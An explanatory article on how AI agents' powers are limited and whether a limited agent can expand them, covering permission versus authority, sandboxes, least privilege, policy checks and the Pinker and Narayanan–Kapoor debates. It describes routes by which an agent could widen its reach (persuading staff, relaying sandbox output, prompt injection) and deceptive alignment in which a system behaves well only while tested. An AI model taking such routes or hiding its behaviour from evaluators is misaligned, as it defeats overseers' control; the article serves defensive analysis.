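# Limits on the powers of AI systems, and whether a limited system can expand them

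## What does it mean for an AI system to have limited powers?

An AI system has limited powers when something prevents it from doing some of what it otherwise could. The limit may be a software rule, a shortage of money or computing time, the need for a person's approval, or a lack of skill. The subject belongs partly to computer security, where researchers have worked on limiting ordinary programs since the 1960s, and partly to the study of risks from advanced AI. It has become a practical matter now that companies connect AI models to email, files and program code.

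One view is that AI systems will hold only the powers that makers and users grant them, and that people can keep those grants under control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI as "normal technology" takes this view even of AI far more advanced than today's. The opposing view is that a system that can use tools, write code, deal with people or improve itself can turn a small grant of power into a large one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a well-known argument that many different goals would give a system reason to do this.

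Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some comes from the word "powers", which can mean what a system is able to do, what it is allowed to do, or what happens in the end.

### The parts of an agent

The systems at issue are mostly agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent as differing from a chatbot by working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input.

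The model at the centre of the loop is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It acts on the world through tools, such as a mail program or a search engine. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes how a tool call works. The model produces a structured request that names an operation, such as "send_email", and fills in the details. A separate layer of software carries the request to the mail service, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. Apart from its influence on whoever reads its words, the model affects the world only through ordinary software, which can block its requests.

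The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, provides the tools and often supplies a memory. Many engineers now call it the "harness", as United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) records. Some authors use the two words for different layers of the same software.

Tools need credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, to prove to a service that a request is authorized. An agent may hold more credentials than its list of tools suggests. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), cloud agents often inherit keys from the environment they run in, along with permission to run commands, access the network and change shared databases.

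The last part is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the external world "directly". The word "directly" is important, as an example will show.

### An office agent

Suppose a company gives one of its managers an agent with three permissions:

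- It may read the manager's calendar, including the text of invitations that other people send.
- It may send email from the manager's address, to anyone.
- It may run code in a sandbox that has no internet connection and keeps nothing from one task to the next.

Suppose an AI agent is not allowed to change a company's calendar, open the email inbox or read the company's files. If it is asked to find an hour for a budget meeting and tell the team, it can still request the calendar, write a short program to compare free hours, run that program in a sandbox and email the team the answer.

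The three tools are of different kinds. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which uses an email assistant as an example, separates retrieval tools, which fetch data, from action tools, which have effects that others can observe. Reading the calendar is retrieval, but it still carries a risk, because an outsider can send an invitation containing text that the model will read.

### Permission and authority

A permission is an action that the rules of a computer system let a program take directly. The office agent has three permissions, but it could bring about many more things by using them. In computer security, everything a program could bring about with its permissions is called its authority.

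The distinction between permission and authority comes from *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on controlling access in operating systems and programming languages. In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read a file and a program called Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can get everything in the file without either program breaking a rule. Miller and Shapiro say that Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through others. Bob's authority depends partly on permissions (Alice may read the file and send messages to Bob) and partly on behaviour (Alice does send the copies). If Alice were rewritten to stop sending copies, Bob would lose this authority even though no permissions had changed.

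The office agent is in Bob's position in several ways. It isn't allowed to change the calendar, but the manager's secretary is, and will probably move Thursday's meeting if the agent emails a request from the manager's address. It isn't allowed to read the company's files, but a colleague who can read them might agree to paste the sales figures into a calendar invitation, where the agent can see them. Code in the sandbox can't reach the internet, but the agent can read what the code produces and email it to someone who runs it on an unprotected machine.

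Permissions can also combine to allow something that none of them allows alone. An agent that can read the manager's calendar knows where the manager will be on Tuesday, and if it can also send email, it can tell a stranger. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that access to a document need not include the right to transmit it, so each boundary that information crosses needs a separate decision.

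Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound an agent's authority. The cautious way uses only the arrangement of permissions and counts every effect that some permitted chain of interactions could produce, whatever the programs in the chain do. The other way also uses what is known about how some of those programs behave, which gives a tighter bound. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds. There are also older formal results on how permissions can spread.

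The cautious bound rules out almost nothing for the office agent, because the agent can write to anyone and people can do a great many things. A useful bound has to rely on facts about how people behave, such as that a payroll clerk never changes bank details without a telephone call. Miller and Shapiro were writing about programs, whose code an analyst can at least inspect. Extending "authority" to effects that run through people is natural for AI agents, but it makes the bounds much less certain.

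Permission also depends on the level of description. At the level of the operating system, the agent's software has permission to open a connection to a mail server, while at the level of the scaffold, the model has permission to call "send_email". The same message reaches a colleague's inbox in both cases. This is roughly what Miller and Shapiro mean when they say that permission is relative to a frame of reference but authority is invariant.

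An agent may be able to do things it is not entitled to do. The office agent's permissions let it write to a journalist, but the manager who asked for a budget meeting never agreed to that. Zhou and Zhang call the part of a user's authority that a task hands over a "grant", and they observe that the availability of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke. They use "authority" for the resources and effects that someone is entitled to, whereas Miller and Shapiro use it for effects that can actually come about. Entitlement bears on whether an agent has overstepped, but whether a system can expand its powers depends on the effects it can cause, authorised or not. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "authority" in the sense of entitlement when it advises that an agent should work out helpful steps for itself but "should not invent new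 authority".

### Capability and power

Capability is what a system is able to do if nothing stops it: its skill. Nobody can observe this in the abstract. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) therefore defines capability as what a system can do under a stated test procedure, and a different procedure may give a different answer. The scaffold matters too. The same model may do better with a memory and a planning module than without, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, note in a report for the Australian government. (In computer security "capability" has an unrelated technical meaning, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The compound "object-capability" comes from there.)

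Power is harder to define. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines it as "the ability to modify one's environment", which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Arguments about catastrophe require a narrower definition, namely the ability to bring about large effects in the world, including against opposition. The office agent's authority to move a meeting is not power in this narrower sense. It lasts only while the secretary goes along with the agent's requests, and ends once the secretary starts checking them with the manager.

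Skill and power can vary independently. A chess program plays better than any human being but has virtually no power. Modern people, the essay points out, differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The essay accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. It disagrees with those who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) about whether people can keep a very capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

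### Where limits can sit

Some limits come from the model's own abilities. If the office agent's model can't find flaws in the sandbox software, the agent won't escape by exploiting them. This limit stays in place without any upkeep, but the maker can remove it just by releasing a better model.

Training a model to refuse, or to stop and ask, also limits it from the inside. Anthropic constructs ambiguous situations in training and reinforces Claude's choice to pause instead of assuming an answer. The company reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. That is evidence of a tendency, which is weaker than a barrier. In an attack called prompt injection, instructions hidden in an email or a web page can sometimes divert a model from its user's wishes, and Anthropic says its defences against this, including training, are no guarantee.

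Software outside the model enforces its permissions. In some of Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read the calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation. If the software is sound and nobody changes the setting, a blocked action stays blocked no matter what text the model produces. Security engineers usually recommend least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job.

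Limits on resources are also enforced from outside the agent. Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey track a budget as the agent works and reject calls that exceed it. The office agent might be allowed to send twenty emails a day and use ten minutes of computing time. Because one email is enough to give away a secret, a cap like this is better at limiting how much the agent does than what it does.

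The remaining place for a limit is approval by a person, which depends on what the person sees and how carefully they look. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends that a request for confirmation describe the real external effect, including the recipients and the attachment, because a bare "continue?" gives the user almost no information. Approval can also loosen limits. In Zhou and Zhang's definition, it may permit one sensitive operation or expand the grant itself, and a hurried user may not notice which of these they have approved.

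### Four ways for an agent's powers to grow

"The agent expanded its powers" can describe four different events, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The agent may gain new permissions. The manager might switch on calendar editing, or code in the sandbox might find a key to the whole inbox that someone left there by mistake. The second case is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions, or the use of them, beyond what was granted. Reid and colleagues describe a less dramatic route, in which a running agent picks up new tools and channels that nobody considered when designing the system. Growth of this kind is comparatively easy to document because an investigator can compare the permissions before and after. A single well-recorded case proves that it can happen.

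The agent may instead get more authority from the same permissions. For example, it might learn which colleagues act on an email without checking. Its authority can also grow while it does nothing. If the company installs a program that books travel for anyone who emails a request, the office agent can then book flights. A review of the agent's own permissions would show no change. Finding the evidence requires tracing effects through other programs and people, which takes longer and leaves more room for argument about causes.

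More skill is different again, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take human professionals and then finds the longest tasks that agents complete at a given success rate. These results show what a system can do under test conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of what it can't do. Reid and colleagues warn that testing can't establish that a capability is absent when someone has an incentive to hide it. A higher score also doesn't show that an agent has gained any permission or moved any meeting. Skill contributes to these indirectly, because a more persuasive writer gets more colleagues to agree and a better programmer is more likely to find the flaw in the sandbox.

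Finally, the agent may gain resources, such as money, computing time, accounts or additional copies of itself. Reid and colleagues point to agents that run for a long time and accumulate more resources, reputation and information than anyone envisaged in any single decision to deploy them. The office agent's sandbox keeps nothing between tasks, but a scaffold with a memory could store months of the manager's appointments and a record of who had been helpful. An auditor can count money and computing hours, but would find it much harder to measure what those months of appointments would let the agent do.

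## Why would AI systems be given only limited powers?

The expectation that AI systems will have only limited powers is based mainly on how people and organisations behave. A company that buys an agent has reasons not to give it control of the payroll on the first day, and the same reasons apply more strongly to control of hospitals and power grids.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued since 2018 that people would not give an untested AI control of the world. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract in Popular Science from his book *Enlightenment Now*, discusses stories in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire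 brains but can't understand a simple request. His 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* adds that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their early twentieth-century highs, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. Pinker thinks it absurd that a society so obsessed with safety would suddenly put untested machines in charge of the physical world. His 2026 *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* still calls most AI doom scenarios "preposterous".

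In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining dangerous power as they become more capable. They say people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on that and work instead on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act as people intend.

Neither statement comes as a list of premises, but the reasoning needs something like these four:

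1. Skill alone gives an AI system little power. It also needs permissions, money, machines and cooperation, and people control those.
2. The people who control them have strong reasons to withhold them from a system that hasn't proved reliable.
3. They can find out whether a system is reliable by trying it in minor roles first.
4. Anyone who ignores these reasons controls too little to let an AI system cause a catastrophe.

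If all four are true, no unreliable system will get enough power to do catastrophic harm. The fourth gets the least attention, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Other people hold the resources

Pinker borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent AI designs a faster chip for itself to run on but still needs someone to make it. Fabrication plants need enormous amounts of energy, materials from around the world and specialised equipment, all of which take time to acquire. Pinker concludes that without human cooperation, an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

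Pinker makes a related point about knowledge in an exchange hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He argues that clinical trials and particle accelerators yield data at a rate set by the world, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagines simulated copies of Einstein and other great thinkers running a thousand times faster than the originals. He grants that they would still have limited means of manipulating the physical world, but expects that people would soon have little left to do except understand the AIs' outputs and implement them.

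In that scenario, people do what the AIs suggest because the suggestions are good, not because anyone forces them. So the need for human cooperation slows an AI system down and gives people a chance to refuse, but it is not evidence that they would.

Much of Pinker's long quarrel with the blogger Scott Alexander is about skill rather than resources, and on skill, events have gone against Pinker. In 2022 he doubted that larger versions of the language model GPT-3 would avoid its silly mistakes. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that they did, and that an OpenAI model has since solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. The claim about resources still holds, because solving Navier-Stokes doesn't give a model a bank account or a chip factory.

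### Why owners would hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will limit AI systems' powers mainly out of commercial self-interest. They predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors "to make business sense". How much harm an error does depends on the job. If an office agent books the wrong hour, its owner has to apologize, but if it pays the wrong supplier, its owner loses money.

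They cite their survey of about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim, as evidence that organisations already respond to this. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer and more complex models were rare or absent, and the researchers think safety is a major reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of reputation and regulation encouraging safety is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the field in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber eventually had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety practices helped cause these outcomes. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of companies in an industry where crashes are public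 and investigators can usually trace them to the car.

Social media companies had little reason to be careful with their recommendation algorithms, because it is hard to show that an algorithm caused a particular harm. Office agents will cause some harms that are easy to trace, such as a payment to the wrong account, and others that are hard to trace, such as a slight bias across a thousand hiring shortlists.

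History also suggests that self-interest alone does not make companies operate safely. In the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, companies passed the costs of poor safety on to other people until regulation made the companies bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same lesson and want regulation where market incentives fall short.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to Pinker's use of the same history. He replies that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it can't be a reason to stop pointing them out. He adds that advanced societies with such a culture still produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Russell also reports that the world added new nuclear capacity in 1991–2010 at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before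 Chernobyl. Societies did hold back a dangerous technology, but only after the accident. The falling death rates Pinker cites came from the same kind of learning, which works as long as the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold power from an unreliable AI system, but competition could also give them a reason to hand power to one that seems reliable. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay of one employee's personal views, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI assistance. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers and owners have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel".

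Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that if a person must approve every action, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor wins. They favour cheaper controls, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and least privilege. They also don't think AI alone will do much better than people using AI, except in a few areas such as chess. This view rests partly on their prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, keeping people in charge gets more expensive, and the business case for it weakens.

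### What laws and official guidance require

Some governments have made laws for these reasons. The European Union's AI Act has no separate rules for agents, but its rules for "high-risk" systems apply to an agent that does high-risk work, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

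A breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to sixteen months.

None of this directly limits an agent's permissions. A firm could give an agent very wide access and still satisfy Article 14 if a competent person could understand what it was doing and stop it. An agent that only arranges meetings would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

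In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets requirements for federal agencies using AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. If they can't meet these requirements, they must stop using the system unless an official grants a waiver.

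Singapore's guidance is specifically about agents and comes closer to limiting their powers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. But the framework is voluntary. In these three cases, binding rules ensure that someone can intervene, but limiting the agent's powers is only recommended.

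### Earning trust in minor roles

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably where less is at stake long before it gets access to consequential decisions. Their example is a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A machine that lacked common sense, like the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, would therefore fail at errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

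Each round of driving by self-driving cars produced data that improved the next, but safety concerns limited how far each round could go beyond the last. The process took more than two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar process in hours because its mistakes hurt nobody.

A clean record is only limited evidence that a system is reliable. If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tasks, that limit is about one in a thousand, which is low enough for buying office supplies but far too high for running a power grid. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

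AI systems may not be given only limited powers. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in the test data. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to explain why medicine adopts complex models slowly, but in this case a system was also given a consequential role because its tests had measured the wrong thing.

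The sepsis tool could not detect that it was being tested. A more capable system might behave well because it detects signs of a test, or because it does not yet have enough power to gain from behaving badly. The paperclip errand wouldn't expose such a system, since a robot that can predict that theft will get it shut down has a reason to pay at the till.

Pinker's argument has the same gap, because understanding what people want is different from caring about it. In a 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he says that intelligence means satisfying many goals and that pursuing one regardless of everything else is a kind of stupidity. He allows that a neural network trained towards a single goal might be stupid in this way, and he prefers systems whose goals people can inspect. Russell argues that a machine may be aware that its plan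 causes problems for people and still not treat them as problems, because they lie outside its objective.

The forecast *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, includes a scenario of this kind. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) summarises it as a story in which a superintelligent AI bides its time until "it looks like alignment was solved", brings cures and prosperity, and later exterminates humanity. Pinker finds the story incredible, but the humans in it wrongly believe they have checked the system, so they don't make the mistake that he calls self-refuting.

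Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already look for deception when they evaluate powerful models. Better AI helps defenders detect deception as well as helping models deceive, but defenders have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the model. Other safeguards, such as financial controls and well-defended infrastructure, would still hinder a system that got past the tests.

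This may turn out to be right, but it changes what the argument depends on. Trial in minor roles is attractive because an organisation can watch what a system does without understanding how it works. Once deception is possible, a good record counts only to the extent that someone can check that the system isn't behaving well just because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the value of looking inside a model depends on its design and on how much people invest in the methods. Staged adoption protects well against a system that makes mistakes, but most of the protection against a deceptive one has to come from detection and the other safeguards.

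"AI as Normal Technology" classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is less reassuring for deception because, unlike an asteroid, a deceptive AI system could change its behavior when observed, which would make the uncertainty harder to resolve.

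### Those who don't hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large exclusion, since armed forces exist to bring about large effects against opposition and so have reasons to give machines the kind of power that arguments about catastrophe require.

In a 2026 dispute, a supplier faced heavy losses for insisting on limits, the reverse of what the commercial argument predicts. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the US Department of Defense promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat, which would have forced firms such as Amazon and Google to cut their ties with it, and Anthropic sued. The dispute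 was about who sets the limits, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon wants unsupervised weapons.

The law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

Civilian exceptions are possible too. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a company so large that its carelessness could do catastrophic damage before the market punished it, for example because its agent controlled almost every consumer device. They argue that such concentrated power would be a bigger problem than the AI accident, and recommend decentralisation. They also consider an obscure user whose agent escapes and copies itself. For this case, they rely on defences elsewhere, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure.

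These proposals are meant to make careless actors less dangerous, but they don't show that such actors already control too little to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription at once. The fourth premise is mostly prescription, because whether it becomes true depends on what governments and companies do.

### The position in November 2026

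Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the core of the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, and expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again gives a timescale of decades, not months or years.

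One change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. The 2025 essay said this might be possible but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely, and it said little about how to tell which was happening. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take the prospect seriously and plan regular tests to give early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. They intend to repeat the tests with newer models.

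They also now expect more of institutions. In 2025 they presented the existing controls around important decisions mainly as layers of protection. In the new statement they still treat institutions as a source of stability, but call for serious reform. They also make resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central and call it the most neglected defence. Resilience was already their main policy recommendation in 2025, so this is mainly a change of emphasis.

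The authors now criticise people who want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. This creates some tension with the argument for limited powers, because slow institutions help keep AI systems out of consequential roles. In medicine, for instance, they ask whether drug testing could be faster and more efficient, perhaps with more of it done by computer simulation. This would be a problem only if the faster tests caught fewer harms, because a system or its products could then reach patients with less proof of reliability than the 2025 argument assumed.

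## How are an AI agent's permissions set and enforced?

The main ideas for limiting an agent's permissions are about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Universities still teach them, and Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original page. The principles that matter most for agents are least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

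Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

Fail-safe defaults mean starting from no access and listing what is allowed, rather than starting from full access and listing what is forbidden. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to allow something an agent needs, the agent fails and its owner soon finds out. With the opposite approach, nobody notices when the administrator forgets to forbid something dangerous, because everything still works normally.

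Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change after the check. If software checks at nine o'clock that an agent may send email and keeps relying on that result, the agent can go on sending email after a manager withdraws the permission at noon.

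### Why programs hold more than they need

Most programs have far more permissions than they need. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, a card game that needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On an ordinary operating system, it can also read the user's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any rules.

Two Unix commands that do the same job show why. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, copies one file to another. The command line gives `cp` two names, and `cp` has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs all of the user's authority over files.

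The other command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Here the command line opens both files and hands `cat` two direct connections to them. `cat` could do its work with those connections and nothing else. (In practice, it still runs with all the user's authority, because that is how these systems start every program.)

An agent that has the password to a whole mailbox but only needs to read one invitation has, like `cp`, more access than its task requires. Its scaffold could instead fetch the invitation and give the agent only the text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to agents that write software. It argues that a single policy for a whole task can't give two agents different authority, and proposes a scaffold that can.

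The `cat` method is easy when the user knows in advance which files the job involves. An agent repairing a failing program may need to search the files before anyone knows which ones the repair involves.

### One request through five layers

Suppose the manager asks the office agent to find a free hour next week for the budget meeting and tell the team.

The scaffold first gives the model a list of tools, such as tools for reading the calendar, sending email, and running code. If the list has no tool for changing the calendar, the model has no direct way to change it. Microsoft's guidance on agents recommends curating this list. The model still decides which of the listed tools to use, when, and with what details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that least privilege also has to cover whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the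 call, how much data comes back, and what an agent passes to its helpers.

A policy check covers some of this. *Progent* (2025) describes software that checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, the details that the model fills in. For the office agent, the rules might allow access only to next week's calendar and messages only to addresses inside the company. The software would then block a message to anyone outside the company, but the model would still choose the words of a message to a colleague. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) says such checks provide a genuine guarantee at the boundary they govern, but can still permit a call based on outdated evidence, as when someone has already cancelled the meeting.

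For the calendar and mail services, the scaffold can supply a credential that expires within minutes and covers only certain operations. The service then rejects any other request, even if the scaffold is faulty. Until the credential expires, the model decides which of the permitted operations to perform.

Limits can get lost on the way from the policy to the credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that just permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would deliver the summary, or anything else, to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system violates as

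α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything they let the agent do. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. Software can check the condition only if the policy and the tools' effects have simple enough descriptions, the translation misses nothing, and no effect bypasses the controls.

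Next, the model writes a short program to find the free hours and runs it in the sandbox. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a strict sandbox can work. All network traffic goes through a gateway that the agent can't reconfigure, most of the file system is read-only, and the agent runs under an ordinary user account that can't gain administrator rights. Any program the agent starts inherits the same limits. The model still decides what the code computes and how to use the result.

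Finally, the scaffold may hold the email until the manager approves it. The manager then decides whether to send it, although the model has chosen what to propose and a busy manager may not read it closely. Microsoft recommends extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges.

Suppose the agent's message also mentions the manager's medical appointment on Tuesday. The email tool is on the list of allowed tools, the recipients are colleagues, the credential is valid and the sandbox isn't involved. Only the manager could stop the message, by refusing to approve it.

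### Limits in software and limits in a prompt

The manager could also write "email only the team" in the agent's instructions. The model would usually comply, but text in an outsider's invitation might override the instruction, though not a software rule. Microsoft warns that relying on prompts instead of hard authorisation boundaries exposes the agent to prompt injection and lets its work drift beyond its purpose.

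In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) tested whether instructions and training could keep a small model from using more authority than each task needed. When instructed not to, the model still completed the task with excess authority in 4.56 percent of 2,896 trials. Training the model to avoid this reduced the figure to 0.79 percent. Safe successes rose from 64 to 98 percent in the best of three training runs, while the other two reached about 86 percent on a smaller test. Tu and Tu conclude that training is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

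Prompts are still useful, because no simple rule can express an instruction such as "don't mention anything embarrassing". In some systems, a language model writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them. Progent has an option to have a model write a policy for each request, and the model can update that policy during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that if a tool returns hostile text, the update may loosen the policy. The software would then enforce a policy that an attacker had influenced.

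### Fixed permissions

The simplest way to set permissions is to fix them when deploying the agent. An administrator can review them once, and nothing the model reads will change them. But a fixed set has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it gives the agent more access than nearly any single task needs.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. With one common type of credential, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. The paper also cites a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

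Fixed permissions also last too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that needs a second file for one step of a programming task. A fixed list gives the agent access to that file for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access on request, under a rule declared beforehand, and removes it when the step ends. *CreepScope* (2026) measures these leftover permissions and distinguishes them from permissions the task never needed. Even if every call is checked correctly, an agent can keep permissions long after it needs them.

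### Permissions derived from the task

An alternative is to derive the permissions from the user's request. One reason, given in *SkillScope* (2026), is that an action may be legitimate in one task and excessive in another.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that grants a permission only if three checks allow it: a fixed ceiling for each department, a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs, and a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to the web. The model makes its prediction before the agent starts, so a compromised agent can't change it. But an attacker who can alter the task description could make the model approve too many permissions.

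Noyan used 600 invented office tasks and kept 100 of them for the test. Each of the fifteen permissions had a weight from 1 to 3 based on its risk. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent of the total weight compared with granting all fifteen permissions every time, and adding the small model raised this to 84.4 percent. These figures include needed permissions that the system removed by mistake.

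*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a narrower method, PAuth, which aims to authorise exactly the operations that a user's request implies. Its test set contains 100 tasks and 634 calls that depart from those tasks, for example by changing the amount or recipient of a payment. PAuth is also meant to block calls when the request leaves a sensitive detail open, as in "pay whatever the bill says". The agent can avoid this block by finding out the detail before it submits the task.

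### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent's permissions widen on request and then shrink back. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it can ask for, and the organisation sets a ceiling, a list of combinations of permissions that no agent may hold. Anything the agent borrows beyond the baseline lasts for a limited time and uses up part of a budget that refills.

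The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum runs over all the permissions that the agent has borrowed. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, and equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present.

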